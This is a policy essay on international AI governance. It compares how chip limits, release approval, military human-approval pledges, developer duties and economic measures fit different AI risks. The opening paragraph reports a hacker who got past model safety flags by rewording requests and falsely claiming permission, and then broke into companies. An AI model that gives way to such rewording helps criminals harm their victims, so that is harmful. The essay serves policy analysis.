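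Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is impossible to keep dangerous models from criminals. Uren describes a hacker with limited skills who used two older American models to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past these by rewording the requests and claiming to have permission. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with a model on a private computer, and therefore that governments should concentrate on defense.

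This argument is convincing for ordinary hacking, but less so for the strongest new models, because a delay of a few months lets defenders repair thousands of flaws. Biological attacks differ because people cannot install a patch against a new pathogen, and vaccines take months or longer. Keeping dangerous abilities out of published models is therefore more valuable in biology. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, so governments can hinder attacks without regulating AI, for example by requiring DNA manufacturers to screen their orders.

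### Military use

A defense ministry might buy or train a model, connect it to sensors and weapons, and let it recommend or select targets. The harm may then depend on whether a setting requires an officer's approval. None of the five objects covers that setting, because the same chips, data center and model weights can be used with or without the approval requirement.

The United States and China discussed this kind of rule in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that both presidents agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said the agreement covered "any military decisions", which is much broader. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to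 steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says AI should always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. The word "involved" could mean very little. For example, an officer who approves 100 targets an hour would be involved, but would have only 36 seconds for each. An inspector could watch a demonstration with the approval step switched on, but the army could switch it off later.

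Unverified bans on use have a mixed record. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their production, and many states kept stocks for retaliation. Most of the major powers did not use them against one another in the Second World War, partly because they feared retaliation. A pledge on military AI may similarly hold because both governments have an interest in preventing a machine's mistake from starting a war.

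Limits on chips can slow the development of military AI, but they cannot ensure that an officer makes the decision. The US government pursues both aims separately. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Concentration of power

A company or government with much better AI than anyone else could use that AI to replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation it would otherwise need. It could then ignore voters, courts or rivals. It could do this without releasing the model, so a rule that applies only at release would not prevent it.

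Duties on developers fit this path best. They could require companies to disclose new capabilities to more than one public body, keep records of who directs their most powerful systems, and prevent a few executives from secretly changing a model's instructions. A limit on one owner's share of the world's chips would be easier for foreign inspectors to check, but it would not constrain a president or ruling party that took control of several companies at once.

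Some remedies for misuse can increase this risk. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a private company decided which organizations could use one of the strongest tools for finding flaws in everyone's software. The US government exercised similar power in June when it ordered that foreign nationals be cut off. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls that order unprecedented. Publishing weights would spread power more widely but make attacks easier.

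An international agreement is a limited remedy for concentrated power in any case, because the state that promises to enforce it may be the one accumulating that power. Few governments would let foreign inspectors judge how they divide authority at home.

### Economic disruption

Economic disruption comes from widespread use of AI. Employers find that a model can do a job more cheaply, they replace workers or hire fewer, and people lose income faster than they can find other work. Every step can be lawful, and the models involved can pass all their safety tests.

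A training limit could prevent later models from taking over more jobs, but it would not affect the use of existing models. A freeze on chips would also leave a great deal of computing capacity available. If one H100 can serve about a dozen AI agents at once, a tenth of the 44 million H100-equivalents in use in mid-2026 could run more than 50 million agents. Many of these agents could not replace a worker, but a cap on chips would still have to be very low to protect employment by itself.

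A cap on inference would act more directly. Caputo suggests that cloud companies could track large amounts of inference, though to decide which models count as frontier models. Regulators could not tell from such records whether a model was replacing an accountant or helping one. Taxes, unemployment insurance and training programs can respond to the loss of income itself, and a country can adopt them without inspecting other countries' data centers. An international agreement might still help if governments feared that companies would move abroad to avoid an AI tax.

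### What a mismatch costs

Suppose governments wanted to use the MIRI draft's chip limit to stop criminals from training a small model that helps design toxins. If the model took 10^21 FLOP, an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could train it in about 17 hours. To make the training take two years, as the draft's limit does for a run of 10^24 FLOP, governments would have to lower the limit to about one sixtieth of an H100, which is slower than many gaming laptops.

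Governments would have to search homes and offices, and a criminal could still download an existing model and fine-tune it with comparatively little computation, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. These searches would be expensive and intrusive, and might leave inspectors less time for the large clusters that chip limits can control.

The opposite mistake is to regulate release when the danger arises inside the company. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. This rule could keep a dangerous hacking tool from the public, but it would not cover a model that stays inside the company, like the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

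Suppose a company asks for approval to deploy a model, waits 90 days, and uses the model during that time to double the speed of its own research. By the time officials decide, the company has made progress that would have taken about six months at its old pace. If they refuse, it can use the chips it had reserved for customers to do even more research. Belfield likewise argues that scrutiny at deployment is not enough if someone can steal the model first or if its capabilities can cause serious harm.

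A rule can also apply to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. In this analysis, a weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe because the developer then leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. But specialists sometimes add dangerous abilities themselves. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that a company whose product is much more capable than the underlying model should take at least some responsibility for the risks.

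### One agreement or several

Some drafters would focus an agreement on the most serious risk. Scher and colleagues concentrate on superintelligence, and Miotti wants a treaty that bans it. Their best argument is that human extinction is irreversible, while societies can recover from most cyberattacks and recessions. Negotiators also have limited time and goodwill. Each additional subject gives some government another reason to refuse to sign, and a dispute about jobs or open models could delay a limit on the most dangerous training.

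Recent diplomacy supports a narrow approach. On the day President Trump reportedly agreed to human involvement in military decisions, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he opposed worldwide rules. He may accept a specific promise more readily than a general system.

Belfield, by contrast, would pair the chip agreement with three other institutions, including a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies to develop AI. The best argument for separate instruments is that AI can cause harm in different ways. A treaty that stopped every large training run would leave criminals with the open models they already have. Separate instruments can also start at different times, and if a government leaves one, the others can continue.

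Rules aimed at different risks can interfere with one another. A rule that keeps model weights secret may protect against hackers while giving a few companies more power. A government accused of breaking a limit on chips might retaliate by ignoring a pledge on military use.

Separate instruments seem the better choice, provided that foreign access to data centers and laboratories, which is scarce, is used to address the gravest risk. Only the limits on training and research depend heavily on that access. National laws and police cooperation can deal with much of the misuse, and a military pledge can begin without inspectors. Governments should not delay a limit on training until they have settled the rest.
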